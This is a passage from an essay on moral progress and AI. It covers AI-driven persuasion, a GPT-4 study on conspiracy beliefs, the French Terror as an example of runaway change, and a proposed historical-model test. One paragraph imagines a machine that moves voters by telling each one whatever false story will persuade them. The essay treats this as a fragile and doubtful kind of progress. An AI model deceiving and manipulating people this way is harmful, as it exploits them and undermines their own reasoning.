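Opinion changes partly because older people die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life, which may slow this replacement. Change can come faster through court rulings, cheap substitutes for a harmful practice, or the discovery that many people already agree with a reform.

Better conversation might help as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short dialogues with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted for a couple of months. An AI system can answer each person's particular objections without losing patience. But conspiracy theories make factual claims, and someone can learn that a supposed plot never happened without giving up anything she values, so the result may not carry over to moral views.

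An AI's patience would also help anyone who wanted to spread falsehoods. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that AI could give every cause, however wild, an army of skilled lobbyists and marketers. People might respond by becoming more stubborn, and then good moral arguments would spread more slowly than they do now.

Suppose a machine persuades a country to close its factory farms by telling each voter whatever false story will move them most. This is moral progress in Sauer's wide sense, because many animals escape a miserable life, but not in Buchanan and Powell's narrower sense, because the voters have not reasoned better or become more compassionate. The gain would also be fragile, since a rival with the same machine could just as easily persuade voters to reopen the farms. Persuasion is more plausibly progress if it works mainly when the conclusion is well supported, and if people keep their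 new view after learning how the machine changed their minds.

### Telling runaway progress from runaway change

Moral change can feed itself without being progress, so its speed doesn't show whether morals are improving. During the Terror of 1793–94 in revolutionary France, leaders who spoke constantly of virtue sent thousands of people to the guillotine. Each round of accusations encouraged the next, because anyone who pleaded for mercy came under suspicion. Georges Danton, who had helped create the court that tried the accused, was condemned by it and guillotined in April 1794. Maximilien Robespierre, who had helped bring Danton down, was guillotined in July.

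To tell runaway moral progress from runaway change, observers would need to choose a standard before the change began, such as how many people are killed or held captive. If the change were progress, improvements by that standard would come at shorter and shorter intervals, and people would find and reverse their mistakes sooner. Otherwise, new norms would replace old ones just as quickly but without these trends. A moral discovery might show that the standard was wrong, but if reformers could rewrite it after every round of change, any change could count as progress.

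Researchers could try a version of this test on the past, using historical models like those in ProgressGym. They would train one system only on texts written before 1750 and ask it about slavery, and another only on texts written before 1900 and ask it about eugenics. In the twentieth century, more than thirty American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 people under them. A system that was only good at predicting moral change would predict both abolition and the rise of eugenics, whereas if it could recognise moral progress, its answers would support abolition before most people did and oppose eugenics while support for it was still growing.
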